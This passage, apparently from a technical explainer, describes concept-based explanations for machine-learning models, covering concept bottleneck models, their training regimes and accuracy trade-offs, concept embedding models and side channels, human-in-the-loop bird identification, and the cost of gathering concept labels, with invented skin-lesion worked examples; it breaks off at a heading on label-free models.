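# Concept-based explanations: supplying human concepts during training or during prediction

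## What concept explanations are, and when people supply the concepts

A concept-based explanation accounts for a machine-learning model's output in terms of attributes of the input that people can name and recognise. A birdwatcher gives this kind of explanation when she identifies a woodpecker by its striped back and long straight bill. Neural networks don't provide such explanations by default, because their internal calculations use thousands or millions of unnamed numbers. In this field, each nameable attribute is called a concept, and the model's final answer, such as a species or a diagnosis, is called the task label. The research has grown quickly. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than a hundred papers on one family of concept-based models, including two from 2020 and fifty from 2025.

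Most other explanation methods work on the raw input. For an image, they usually produce a heat map that highlights the pixels that contributed most to the output. Suppose a network classifies a photograph of a skin lesion as melanoma, and the heat map highlights the lesion's left edge. The map shows a dermatologist where the evidence lay, but not whether the network responded to the colour there, the ragged border, some dark streaks or a hair lying across the skin. A concept explanation would name the property. *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2023) gives this difference between locating the evidence and saying what it means as the fundamental reason for using concepts. The paper also notes that some heat-map methods can produce the same picture after researchers replace the network's weights with random ones, which suggests that those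 pictures reveal little about what the network learned.

Words alone do not solve that second problem, because the phrase "irregular streaks" can misdescribe a network's workings as badly as a patch of red can.

### Encoder, predictor and a worked example

The plainest way to tie the words to the workings is to make the model calculate its answer from the concepts. A concept bottleneck model (CBM), which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, does this in two stages. The concept encoder, g, takes an input x, say an image, and returns a list of numbers c = g(x), one for each concept in the model's concept set. The task predictor, f, takes that list and nothing else, and returns the output:

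y = f(g(x))

Usually g is a large neural network and f is simple enough to read, often a weighted sum. The letters vary between papers. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) uses f for the encoder and g for the predictor. Knab and colleagues split the encoder into two steps. The first condenses the image into a general numerical summary, and the second extracts the concepts from that summary.

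Take an invented skin-lesion classifier with three concepts. Irregular streaks (c1) are uneven dark lines at the lesion's margin, a blue-white veil (c2) is a hazy bluish film over part of it, and a regular pigment network (c3) is an even mesh of brown lines. Streaks and veil count towards melanoma; the regular network counts against it. The encoder gives each concept a value between 0 (absent) and 1 (present), and the predictor computes

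melanoma score = −2 + 2.5 c1 + 2 c2 − 1.5 c3

The logistic function then turns the score into a probability, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). The weights are chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow and have no clinical basis.

With all three concepts absent, the score is −2 and the probability is about 12%. Streaks alone raise the score to 0.5, or 62%, and streaks and veil together raise it to 2.5, or 92%. A lesion with a regular network and neither warning sign has a probability of 3%. The explanation of each result is the sum itself. For the lesion with streaks alone, the starting value is −2, the streaks add 2.5, and the other two concepts add nothing. If the diagnosis is wrong, either the encoder identified the concepts incorrectly (there were no streaks) or the predictor weighted correctly identified concepts badly. Knab and colleagues count the ability to separate these faults among the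 design's main advantages.

The drawback is that the predictor receives only three numbers. If the true diagnosis also depends on how ragged the border is, the predictor cannot use that information. Formally, a CBM assumes that y is independent of x given c, meaning that once the concept values are known, the image holds no further information about the task label. Three concepts will hardly ever satisfy that condition for a real disease. According to Knab and colleagues, when the condition fails, the model may lose accuracy, or the missing information may end up in concept values that are not meant to carry it, which is called leakage.

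### Choosing a concept and linking it to data

The amount of human work behind "human concepts" can vary considerably, and a distinction from Knab and colleagues helps explain why. They separate concept semantics (which concepts to use and what each one means) from concept grounding (how a model detects those concepts in data).

A few dermatologists could choose and define the skin classifier's concepts in an afternoon. They would agree to include blue-white veil, for example, and write down what counts as one. But a written definition doesn't enable a network to find a veil in a photograph. The developers also need to link the concept to data, traditionally with a large set of images that people have labelled "veil" or "no veil". A cheaper option is to use a vision-language model, a network that has learned from captioned pictures and can estimate how well the words "blue-white veil" fit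 an image. People still choose the concepts, but the model links them to the images.

Sinha and Zhang also describe unsupervised methods, in which a network forms its own internal "concepts" while it learns the task, and people have to work out afterwards what, if anything, each one means. These methods need no concept labels and scale easily, but Sinha and Zhang rate them as less trustworthy because, without labels, nobody controls what the network learns.

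### Three moments for human input

People can supply concepts during training. For the skin classifier, a dermatologist records which of streaks, veil and regular network appear in each training photograph. These records are concept labels, and they supplement the task label, which might be a biopsy result. One of several procedures then trains the encoder to bring its outputs closer to the concept labels. Sinha and Zhang find that this gives people the most control over what the concepts mean but requires human effort they call "enormous".

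People can also supply a concept after a model has been trained. Suppose a hospital has bought a melanoma classifier that computes a probability directly from pixels, with no concept layer. A dermatologist who wants to know whether veils affect its output can collect a probe set, such as fifty photographs with a veil and fifty without. An analyst runs the photographs through the classifier, finds a pattern in its internal activity that separates the two groups, and measures how sensitive the output is to that pattern. Concept activation vectors, the best-known technique of this type, work roughly this way. The analysis doesn't change the classifier's weights or its diagnoses.

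Finally, a person can correct concept values while the model handles a single case. If the screen shows a high value for regular pigment network but the dermatologist sees no such network in the lesion, she can set the value to 0, and the predictor recomputes the probability from the corrected list. This correction is called an intervention, and it requires no retraining. Knab and colleagues illustrate it with a photograph of a living room in which the encoder has wrongly scored "bed" at 0.8. When a user changes that value to 0, the output changes to "living room".

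The term "inference time" is confusing because it covers both describing concepts and correcting them. Inference means running a model after training, which is true of both activities, but they have little else in common. An analyst can describe a concept once, with no patient waiting, and learn something about the model's behaviour over many cases without changing any of their results. A correction applies to one patient and changes that patient's result. A claim that people "provide concepts at inference time" might therefore mean that somebody gathered a hundred photographs last year, or that a clinician sits at a screen for every lesion.

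People can also supply concepts during both training and prediction. A standard CBM needs concept labels in training, but interventions during prediction are optional, and it can produce a diagnosis without them. A dermatologist can usefully overwrite the value for "regular network" only because training on labels gave that value its meaning and the predictor a sensible weight for it. Other systems can't make a prediction until a person supplies some input. If the skin classifier had no encoder, for example, the dermatologist would have to fill in the three concept values herself before the classifier could compute the weighted sum.

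### The same division before deep learning

Both ways of using people, as labellers beforehand and as informants during the case, were in place before deep networks took over image recognition.

Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, wanted to recognise animals for which they had no training photographs. They put a layer of attributes between the image and the animal, and linked the attributes to animals using a classic table of how strongly people associate 85 attributes with different animal classes. Detectors for stripes or hooves can learn from photographs of other species, so a new animal needs only its row in the table. This is labelling in advance, and it takes little work because one row serves for every photograph of the animal. However, a zebra is then labelled as having hooves even in a picture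 where long grass hides its feet.

In the same year, *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification* (Kumar, Berg and colleagues, 2009) compared faces using separate yes-or-no classifiers for describable traits such as gender, race and age, each trained on hand-labelled examples. To avoid this labelling, the paper also offered "simile" classifiers, which learn how closely a face, or a region of one, resembles that of a specific reference person. Their outputs are somewhat harder to interpret, because a resemblance to a particular person's mouth is informative only to someone who knows what that mouth looks like.

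Branson, Wah and colleagues had people supply the concepts during prediction. Their system, in *Visual Recognition with Humans in the Loop* (2010), identifies birds through a visual version of twenty questions. It relies on the fact, described in *Crowdsourcing in Computer Vision* (2016), that most people cannot name the species in a photograph but can say accurately whether the bird's belly is black or its bill is hooked.

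A computer-vision program first gives every species a starting probability from the photograph alone. The system then selects the question whose answer should, on average, reduce its uncertainty the most, taking account of the image and of all the answers so far. The user replies, the system updates the probabilities, and the cycle repeats. For a species s, a photograph x and answers a1 to at, the update has the form

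p(s | x, a1, …, at) ∝ p(s | x) · p(a1 | s) · … · p(at | s)

In an invented example, computer vision gives species A and species B a probability of 50% each, and people report a hooked bill for 80% of photographs of A and 10% of photographs of B. If someone answers "hooked", A gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 and B gets 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so A's probability rises to 0.40 / 0.45, or 89%. B keeps 11% because the answer could be mistaken. As *Crowdsourcing in Computer Vision* explains, multiplying the terms this way assumes that people's error rates do not depend on how the image looks and that their answers are independent of one another. Both assumptions are less likely to hold when a photograph is blurred.

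To estimate the terms p(a | s), the researchers took 25 questions, covering 288 yes-or-no attributes, from a birdwatching website and paid online workers to answer them and rate their own confidence. So even a system that consults a person during prediction depended on human concept judgements that its designers had gathered beforehand.

Hays's lecture slides, *Data Sets and Crowdsourcing*, give the results on 6,033 photographs of 200 bird species. Vision alone identified 19% of the birds, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. Users' answers alone reached 66%, and the two together reached 69%. *Object Recognition with Human in the Loop Intelligent Frameworks* (2019) gives the same 19% but attributes the 66% to vision and answers combined, so the three-point gain from adding vision is uncertain. Both sources show a large gain from human answers. Vision more clearly reduced effort, cutting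 the average number of questions before a correct identification from 11.11 to 6.43. Hays points out that this figure assumes users always recognise the right species when the system proposes it, which is generous because these users could not name the bird to begin with.

*The Ignorant Led by the Blind* (Branson, Van Horn and colleagues, 2014) presents a later and larger version of the system and describes its approach as taking feedback "at classification time instead of during learning". On a newer set of bird photographs, again with 200 species, the researchers raised the accuracy of computer vision alone from 10.3% to 56.8% and cut the average time per bird from 58.4 seconds to 20.53. Better vision doesn't explain all of the time saved, because they also added multiple-choice questions, which are faster than a series of yes-or-no questions.

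A list of questions and answers also looks much like an explanation. *Interpretable by Design* (2022) builds a classifier around such sequences. In one of its examples, two queries about the bill's length and shape are enough to pick out a Groove-billed Ani from a group of similar black birds. In the 2010 system, though, the answers explain only part of the result, because its vision program went directly from pixels to species, bypassing the named attributes. The CBM literature calls such a route a side channel, and a strict bottleneck doesn't have one.

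### Grounds for comparison

The amount of labelling is the easiest difference to quantify. With 5,000 training photographs, the skin classifier would need 15,000 expert judgements before it could be used on patients. Probe sets of a hundred photographs per concept would need 300. Corrections require no advance labelling beyond what the model already needed, but they take someone's time on every case for as long as the model is used.

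Usability is about whether people can do what the method asks of them. Laypeople can work with bird attributes, but tree attributes are apparently harder. *Crowdsourcing in Computer Vision* reports that Lee and Crandall's 2014 system for identifying trees asked users which trees looked alike because naming the attributes was too hard. Practicality is about the setting in which the model has to work. Poeta and colleagues begin their advice on choosing a method by asking whether the user can modify the model and whether labelled concepts exist. A hospital that bought its classifier may well be unable to modify it and have no labelled concepts. Interventions also require qualified staff to watch the screen.

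Explanation quality is harder to assess. An explanation should match what the model computed, and its concept values should represent the concepts they are named after. A CBM's design guarantees that its output is computed from the concept values, since the predictor receives nothing else, but it doesn't guarantee that those values represent the named concepts. When someone probes a finished model from outside, they still have to show that the explanation meets both requirements.

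## Training a model on human concept labels

Developers can train a CBM on human concept labels in several ways, and the choice affects what the finished concept values mean.

Each training example is a triple (x, c, y). For the skin classifier, x is a photograph, c is a dermatologist's record, such as (1, 0, 0) for streaks with no veil and no regular network, and y is the biopsy result. An ordinary neural network learns from x and y alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes a simple way to convert one into a CBM. Developers resize one of its layers to have exactly one unit per concept, then add a training penalty that pulls each unit towards its concept label.

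This penalty is the concept loss, L_C. For a yes-or-no concept, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the encoder assigned to the correct answer. If a photograph shows a veil, an encoder output of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and an output of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. The concept loss for the photograph is the sum of the losses for all the concepts. The task loss, L_Y, similarly compares the model's final output with y. For quantities on a scale, such as the severity of a disease, developers often use the squared difference instead.

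### Independent, sequential and joint training

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of combining these losses. Each formula below sums over the training examples i, and training adjusts the encoder g and predictor f to minimize the sum.

Independent training fits the two parts separately, both on the human labels:

g minimises Σ L_C(g(xᵢ), cᵢ)

f minimises Σ L_Y(f(cᵢ), yᵢ)

The encoder gets no information about the diagnosis, so each value is its estimate of what the dermatologist would have recorded. The predictor learns from the dermatologist's records, and its weight for "veil" describes how recorded veils relate to melanoma. Problems arise after training, when the predictor receives the encoder's estimates instead, because these contain mistakes and in-between values that were absent from its training data.

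Sequential training fits the encoder in the same way, then trains the predictor on the encoder's outputs:

f minimises Σ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ)

The concept values are the same as under independent training, but the weights can differ. If the encoder often mistakes hairs for streaks, the predictor can learn to rely less on the streaks value. The weight on streaks then reflects both the encoder's reliability and the medical importance of streaks.

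Joint training fits both parts at once:

f and g minimise Σ [L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ L_C(g(xᵢ), cᵢ)]

Errors in the diagnosis now change the encoder too, so concept values can move away from their labels wherever this improves the diagnosis. λ sets how much concept errors count. As λ approaches 0, the model becomes an ordinary network whose units have no fixed meaning, and a very large λ gives much the same result as sequential training.

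Suppose the skin classifier is trained on a melanoma that has a ragged border but none of the classifier's three concepts. If the encoder correctly outputs 0 for all three, the predicted probability of melanoma is 12%, the task loss is 2.13 and the concept loss is 0. Raising the veil value to 0.5 increases the probability to 27% and lowers the task loss to 1.31, but it raises the concept loss to 0.69. With λ = 2, the total loss rises from 2.13 to 2.70, so training discourages the change. With λ = 0.01, the total loss falls to 1.32, so training favours an encoder that outputs a veil value of 0.5 for lesions with ragged borders, which is one way leakage arises.

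*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), which used the same two datasets as Koh and colleagues, acknowledges that its results depend heavily on λ. *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* (2022) describes a trade-off in which joint training gives higher task accuracy but less robust concept learning than sequential training.

### Results on knee X-rays and birds

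Koh and colleagues' X-ray task used 36,369 observations of 4,172 patients, each of one knee at one visit. The model predicted the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, a standard measure of how severe osteoarthritis looks on an X-ray, which ran from 0 to 3 after the researchers merged the two lowest grades. The ten concepts, also graded by radiologists, included bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space at particular places in the knee. The researchers dropped eight other concepts that were absent from at least 95% of the X-rays, because the encoder had too few positive examples to learn them and including them made the model's grade predictions worse.

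The bird task used 11,788 photographs of 200 species and 112 yes-or-no concepts, such as wing colours and beak shapes. Individual labels were noisy because each came from a single online worker, and workers disagreed about details such as whether a belly was red or reddish-brown. The researchers took a majority vote within each species, so all photographs of a species had the same concept labels. The bird predictor was a weighted sum for each species, while the X-ray predictor was a small three-layer network.

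| Model | Error in X-ray grade | Error in X-ray concepts | Wrong species | Wrong bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential CBM | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint CBM | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | – | 17.5% | – |
| Multitask network | 0.425 | – | 16.2% | – |

The X-ray errors are root-mean-square errors, and the researchers put the X-ray concepts on a common scale before measuring them.

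On the X-rays, the bottleneck didn't reduce accuracy. On the birds, joint training came within 2.4 percentage points of the ordinary network, but the other two regimes lost more than six. The multitask network, which learned to predict the concepts as a side task but didn't have to calculate the species from them, made the fewest mistakes on the birds. The concept labels were therefore useful, and the accuracy was lost because the bottleneck models had to predict the species from only 112 concept values. The concept error of 3.1% on the birds still means three or four wrong attributes per bird. Always answering "absent" would give an error of only about 10%, because a typical bird concept is absent from about nine photographs in ten.

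Concept labels also reduced the number of X-rays that the model needed. With about a quarter of the data, roughly 5,300 observations, a sequential CBM matched an ordinary network trained on all of it. But each observation needed ten concept labels as well as a grade, so labelling that quarter took nearly three times as many individual judgements as grading the whole training set. Koh and colleagues think this trade-off could suit medicine, where getting another example may require an invasive procedure, but a doctor who is already reading an image can add notes more easily. Concept labels helped much less on the bird task, where the joint CBM was only slightly more accurate than the ordinary network when training data were scarce.

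A simplified mathematical case suggests when to expect such savings. Koh and colleagues assumed that all the relationships were linear and compared an independent CBM with a model that predicts y directly. They measured excess error, meaning error beyond what comes from unavoidable noise. As the training set grows,

excess error of the CBM / excess error of the direct model ≤ [(k/d) σ_Y² + σ_C²] / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

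Here k is the number of concepts, d is the number of input values, and σ_Y² and σ_C² are the noise variances of the task labels and concept labels. With ten concepts, 1,000 input values and concept labels that have a tenth of the task labels' noise, the CBM's excess error is at most 10% of the direct model's. If both kinds of label are equally noisy, the limit rises to about 50%. The benefit thus depends on a short list of concepts that people can label consistently.

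Training on concept labels can also make a model rely less on accidental patterns. Koh and colleagues tested this by cutting birds out of their photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. They gave each species its own type of background in training, then shuffled the pairings for the test. The ordinary network misidentified 62.7% of the birds, compared with 48% to 50% for the CBMs. Many species share an attribute such as red wings, so it appeared against many backgrounds in training, and the encoder was less likely to associate it with any one of them. The researchers caution that CBMs might not have this advantage with other concept sets or other kinds of change.

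Both datasets suited the method unusually well. Radiologists use the ten knee concepts to decide the grade. For participants whose knees had never reached a certain grade, nobody had assessed most of the concepts, and the researchers entered zeros, so some of the concept labels followed from the grades. In the bird dataset, the majority vote gave each species one fixed list of attributes, so an accurate list nearly identifies the species. Researchers have since tested CBMs on tasks where the concepts are much less informative about the answer. They have also tried to avoid the need for hand-labelled datasets, which, as Knab and colleagues point out, developers rarely have.

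### When the concept set leaves something out

In symbols, the completeness assumption, that the image adds nothing once the concept values are known, is

p(y | x, c) = p(y | c)

Suppose that 100 lesions show none of the skin classifier's three concepts, and that 12 of them are melanomas with ragged borders. A perfect encoder would give all 100 the values (0, 0, 0), so any predictor must give them the same result, at best a 12% chance of melanoma. A network that reads the pixels could learn to pick out the 12. More training photographs would not help the CBM, but a fourth concept for the border would. However, Knab and colleagues note that a concept set must be small enough for users to inspect as well as sufficient for the task.

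In *Concept Embedding Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) deliberately created a task with incomplete concept labels. They chose eight yes-or-no attributes of celebrities' faces and made each combination a separate class, 256 in all, but gave the models labels for only six attributes. Knowing all six still leaves four possible classes. A concept bottleneck model reached 25.1% accuracy, compared with 26.8% for an ordinary network. The gap is small partly because the ordinary network also did poorly.

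A CBM can also lose accuracy with a complete concept set if its predictor is too simple. In another of their tests, the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. A CBM with a weighted sum for its predictor scored 51%, about the same as guessing, because no pair of weights can express that rule. An ordinary network scored 99%.

### Giving each concept a vector

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' solution, the concept embedding model, represents each concept by a list of numbers, or vector, instead of a single value. From the image, the model computes one vector for the concept being present (v⁺), another for its being absent (v⁻), and a probability p that it is present. The predictor receives a mixture of the two vectors:

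v = p v⁺ + (1 − p) v⁻

If v⁺ is (3, 1), v⁻ is (−1, 2) and p is 0.75, the mixture is (2, 1.25). The concept loss pulls p towards the human label, and the task loss trains the whole model jointly. Because both vectors depend on the image, two lesions can have the same probability of a veil but different veil vectors, and the difference could carry information about a ragged border.

This extra room restored the lost accuracy. The model scored 99% on the "exactly one" task and 30.6% on the faces. On the birds it scored 77.1%, compared with 73.0% for a CBM and 73.4% for an ordinary network. Koh and colleagues' models did better on the same birds, but with a different image network. When the researchers supplied only 28 of the 112 bird concepts, accuracy was still 76.8%. The additional calculations lengthened training steps by less than 10% on the bird and face datasets.

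The explanation became harder to read, though. The bird model uses 16 numbers for each concept, so its predictor receives 1,792 numbers instead of 112. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues regard the vectors as interpretable because they are trained using the concept labels. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the earlier paper, describes concept embedding models as gaining accuracy by leaking extra information from the input, and classes the predictor as non-interpretable. A plot in the 2022 paper supports the 2026 paper's view. The vectors for "white wings" form two groups, one for birds with white wings and one for birds without. Within each group, vectors for birds of the same species lie close together, so they contain information about species that the words "white wings" do not convey.

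### Side channels and concept whitening

Developers can instead leave the concept values as single numbers and add a side channel for information the concepts miss. In a hybrid CBM, the side channel consists of extra units that have no concept labels. With 28 bird concepts, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' hybrid reached 77.2%, slightly above their own embedding model. However, its output also depends on the unlabelled units, so the list of concepts no longer fully explains it. Koh and colleagues warned that a person can't cleanly change one concept in a model with a side channel, because the extra units may duplicate that concept. If the skin classifier's unlabelled units also respond to veils, setting the veil value to 0 removes only some of the veil's influence.

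Concept whitening, which Chen, Bei and Rudin introduced in 2020, uses concept labels inside a model that has no bottleneck. It works on one inner layer of a classifier, whose activity can be pictured as a point in a space with many directions. The method removes the correlations between these directions, then rotates the space during training so that example images of each concept strongly activate a direction reserved for that concept. The example images can come from a separate dataset. An analyst can read how strongly a lesion activates the "veil" direction, but many unnamed directions also contribute to the diagnosis. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues left the method out of their comparison because it has no clear mechanism for correcting a concept.

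### Several readable formulas instead of one

De Santis and colleagues keep single-number concept values and change the predictor. Their model has a small set of formulas, called experts, and a selector network that uses the input to decide which formula applies:

p(y, c | x) = p(c | x) Σₘ p(m | x) p(y | c, tₘ)

The first term is the concept encoder, p(m | x) is the selector, and tₘ is formula number m. In one version, every formula is a weighted sum. In another, a search program builds the formulas from operations the user has approved, so someone uncomfortable with exponentials can exclude them.

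The second version worked best when the true rule was compact. One task was to predict a pendulum's horizontal position from a picture, with its angle as a concept. The search found a formula close to 8 sin θ + 10, which matches the rule behind the data. Its average error was 0.46, the same as with neural networks as predictors, but it used only about six symbols and numbers, compared with 706 for the networks. When the researchers allowed only addition and subtraction, the error rose to 3.80. Rules made only of "and" conditions had an error close to 100% on the full bird dataset, because a single wrong concept among more than a hundred can invalidate a whole rule.

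De Santis and colleagues also removed concepts from the bird dataset and an animal dataset, and found that using several formulas recovered some of the lost performance. The formulas receive only concept values, so the missing information must come through the selector, which acts as a narrow side channel. In the skin classifier, a selector could apply one formula to lesions with ragged borders and another to lesions with smooth ones. The user can read the formula that produced a diagnosis but can't see why it was chosen, because the selector is a black box, as the researchers acknowledge.

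### Concept labels in a generative model

Concept training also works outside image classification. In *Concept Bottleneck Language Models for Protein Design*, Ismail, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) trained models on proteins written as strings of letters, one for each amino acid. They hid a quarter of the letters during training, and the models learned to fill them in. The 718 concepts are database annotations, such as a protein's function or the organism it comes from, and properties that software can calculate from the sequence, such as electric charge. Many proteins lack labels for most concepts, so the concept loss skips the missing labels.

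The encoder estimates all 718 values for the protein. Each value then multiplies a vector that the model has learned for that concept. Unlike the vectors in a concept embedding model, this one is the same for every protein, so it can't carry extra details about a particular input. Those details travel through a side channel, which Ismail and colleagues call the "unknown" embedding. They consider it unavoidable, since a few hundred properties of a whole protein cannot determine which letter belongs in each position. The training objective has three parts:

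L_total = L_MLM + α L_Concept + β L_orth

L_MLM penalises wrong guesses at hidden letters, L_Concept is the concept loss, and L_orth penalises overlap between the side channel and the concept vectors. α and β set the relative weights of these terms. The overlap penalty makes the side channel less likely to duplicate the concepts, but duplication can still occur.

The researchers measured prediction quality by perplexity, which is 1 for a perfect model and 33 for one that guesses at random among all the symbols. On 10,000 antibody sequences, their largest concept model, with 3 billion parameters, scored 2.50, against 3.01 for ESM2, a standard protein model of that size. At 150 million parameters, their model scored 3.20, which was better than ESM2's 4.84 but worse than the 2.97 of another unconstrained model. These results show no sign of a consistent loss from adding concepts. But perplexity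 doesn't measure how much the predictions depend on the concepts, and Ismail and colleagues acknowledge that a model with a side channel may learn to ignore its concept values.

The weights are better evidence that this model used its concepts. A single linear layer combines the concept vectors and the side channel, so a chemist can look up how each concept affects the choice of each amino acid. For electric charge, the acidic amino acids have negative weights and the basic ones arginine and lysine have positive weights, as expected from their chemistry. The researchers also deliberately trained a faulty model that could hardly learn aromaticity, a measure of how many ring-shaped amino acids a protein contains. Its weights for that concept were close to zero, which revealed the fault without further experiments.

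### What the user receives

For a new photograph, the trained skin classifier might return 0.8 for streaks, 0.6 for a veil and 0.2 for a regular network. It multiplies each value by its weight and adds the results, 2.0, 1.2 and −0.3, to the starting value of −2. The total is 0.9, which corresponds to a melanoma probability of 71%. The user gets the values, the weights and the result for every lesion, even if the hospital runs the classifier unattended overnight.

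The weights are the same for every case, so an expert can review them before anyone uses the model. With three concepts, this takes a minute. Koh and colleagues' bird predictor has 112 weights for each of 200 species, or 22,400 in total, and a user would realistically look only at those for the species in question. Their X-ray predictor has no single weight for each concept, because its three layers mix the concepts together. When they replaced it with a single weighted sum, which can be reviewed, accuracy in ordinary use was similar.

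Some later designs change what the user sees. In De Santis and colleagues' mixture, the user also sees which formula the selector chose. With two formulas, "brown underparts" has two possible weights for the Crested Auklet, a seabird, and the user can inspect both. Another model in their comparison calculates new weights for each photograph, so it has no fixed list of weights to review.

With a strict bottleneck, the software can also calculate what the prediction would have been without a given concept. In the example above, removing the veil lowers the score to −0.3 and the melanoma probability from 71% to 43%. The report for that lesion can include both probabilities without a dermatologist having looked at it.

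## What concept labels cost, and what machine-made labels change

Nobody has to look at that lesion, because dermatologists have already looked at thousands of others. With n training examples and m concepts, complete labelling takes

n × m concept labels

so the work grows with every photograph and again with every concept. If the skin classifier's developers decide to add "ragged border" to the concept set, someone has to go back through all 5,000 photographs. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, call the need for labelled datasets the most significant barrier to adopting CBMs in practice.

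### The datasets researchers use

Skirzyński and colleagues used 123 papers to list the ten datasets that appear most often in CBM research. Four of these datasets show how much the labelling work varies.

| Dataset | Task | Examples | Concepts | Labels if complete | Faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200 | Bird species | 11,788 | 312 | 3.7 million | Noisy, missing, subjective, no clear use |
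| CheXpert | Abnormalities in chest X-rays | 224,316 | 14 | 3.1 million | Noisy, missing, subjective |
| SkinCon | Type of skin lesion | 3,230 | 48 | 155,000 | Noisy, subjective |
| Derm7pt | Melanoma or not | 2,022 | 7 | 14,000 | Subjective |

"Noisy" means that some labels are wrong or uncertain. "Missing" covers values such as "not visible" for a bird and "not mentioned" for an X-ray. "Not mentioned" is harder to interpret, because the finding may have been absent or may have gone unrecorded. "No clear use" means that correcting a concept would serve no obvious practical purpose. Skirzyński and colleagues find this problem in half of the ten datasets. Koh and colleagues took their bird photographs from CUB-200 and used 112 of its 312 concepts. CUB-200 has all four faults and appears in 72 of the 123 papers, so a large part of the evidence about CBMs comes from it.

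At an assumed five seconds per label, Derm7pt would take about 20 hours to label, SkinCon 215 hours and CheXpert nearly 4,400 hours, which is more than two years of full-time work. Five seconds may be realistic for an online worker deciding whether a wing is brown, but it is optimistic for someone looking for atelectasis, the collapse of part of a lung, which is one of CheXpert's concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues remark that a concept label can cost as much as a task label. At that rate, adding 14 concepts to a dataset of diagnoses would make it 15 times as expensive, minus whatever an expert saves by answering several questions in one look.

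### One list for a whole species

Labelling each species once would also take much less work than labelling every photograph. In the bird dataset, Koh and colleagues' majority vote gave every photograph of a species the same 112 labels. With 200 species, the finished set contains only 200 × 112 = 22,400 separate decisions, compared with 1.3 million if each photograph had its own labels. A birdwatcher with a field guide could have made those 22,400 decisions directly.

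There are about 59 photographs per species. Suppose workers ticked "white belly" for 35 photographs of one species and left it blank for the other 24. The vote adds the label to all 24. This corrects the photographs where the worker made a mistake, but it also adds a white belly to the labels of photographs where the bird had its back to the camera and its belly can't be seen. Sex and age cause similar errors. A male red-winged blackbird is black with red shoulder patches and a female is streaked brown, so any single list for the species must be wrong about one of them.

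These errors affect what the encoder learns. If a photograph taken from behind is labelled "white belly", the concept loss penalises the encoder for correctly finding no white belly. The encoder can avoid the penalty by recognising the species from other clues and predicting the concept values that go with that species, but then its "white belly" output no longer indicates whether the picture shows a white belly.

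### Asking people for fewer judgements

Developers can collect fewer labels without making each one less accurate, for example by labelling only some of the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained several kinds of model on random subsets of the 112 bird concepts and averaged the results over five subsets. As the number of labelled concepts fell, plain CBMs lost much more accuracy than concept embedding models and hybrids did. The latter two can keep the missing information in their vectors or side channel, so labelling fewer concepts makes their explanations less complete.

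The researchers also checked whether an embedding model trained on 28 of the concepts had learned the other 84 without labels. Simple linear models applied to its vectors identified those concepts with 94.3% accuracy, compared with 91.8% for the hybrid. Training the linear models required labels for the 84 concepts, though, so the test shows that the vectors contained the information but not that anyone could have used it without those labels.

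Another option is to label every concept in only some of the photographs, which is a form of semi-supervised training. The task loss then covers all the examples and the concept loss covers only the labelled ones:

total loss = Σ(all examples) L_Y + λ Σ(labelled examples) L_C

The protein model described above did something similar when it skipped missing labels. The risk is that, for unlabelled examples, only the diagnosis influences the concept values, as if λ were zero. If the labelled photographs come from one clinic and the rest from another, little prevents the veil value from coming to reflect whatever else helps predict melanoma at the second clinic.

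Developers can also choose which labels to buy, a practice known as active learning. Suppose a partly trained encoder gives three lesions veil values of 0.97, 0.04 and 0.52. A dermatologist's label for the lesion at 0.52 will probably improve the encoder most, because the other two labels are likely to confirm its predictions. But choosing the most uncertain cases misses confident mistakes. If the encoder scores every hair as a streak at 0.97, for example, developers who follow this rule will never ask the dermatologist about hairs.

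### Judging features instead of examples

Lage and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Concept-Based Models with Human Feedback*, have people label input features instead of examples. Their method suits hospital records, where each feature counts how often a particular code appears, such as the code for generalized anxiety or the sedative lorazepam. To label one patient as anxious, a clinician has to read the patient's chart, which takes much longer than looking at a photograph. Deciding whether lorazepam belongs with the concept "anxiety" is quick, and the answer applies to every patient. Lage and Doshi-Velez cite a 2006 user study in which people labelled features in a fraction of the time they needed for examples.

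The user begins by giving each concept one obvious code. The software then proposes more codes, one at a time, and the user accepts or rejects each. The software ranks candidates by its estimates of how much each would improve the prediction and how likely the user is to accept it, based on earlier answers about codes that occur in similar records. It refits the task predictor after each acceptance. A user might reject "other insomnia" as a sign of anxiety even though including it would make the predictions more accurate.

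The finished concept is a list of codes, and a patient has the concept if at least one code on the list appears in the record:

c = 1 if Σ aᵢxᵢ ≥ 1, and 0 otherwise

Here xᵢ is the count for code i, and aᵢ is 1 if the user accepted that code and 0 if not. A clinician can read every concept's definition in this model as well as the weights, whereas the encoder in the CBMs described so far is a large network that nobody can read.

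Labelling 10,000 patients for five concepts would take 50,000 judgements, while judging twenty proposals for each concept would take 100, regardless of the number of patients. Lage and Doshi-Velez report that their method recovered the intended definitions far more efficiently than methods based on labelled examples, with similar predictive performance. They simulated the users' answers, so the experiments don't show how consistently real clinicians would respond. The method also needs features that are meaningful individually, and a dermatologist couldn't say whether a single pixel belongs to "blue-white veil". Its rule for combining codes is crude too, because a patient prescribed lorazepam for seizures rather than anxiety would still count as anxious.

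### Label-free concept bottleneck models

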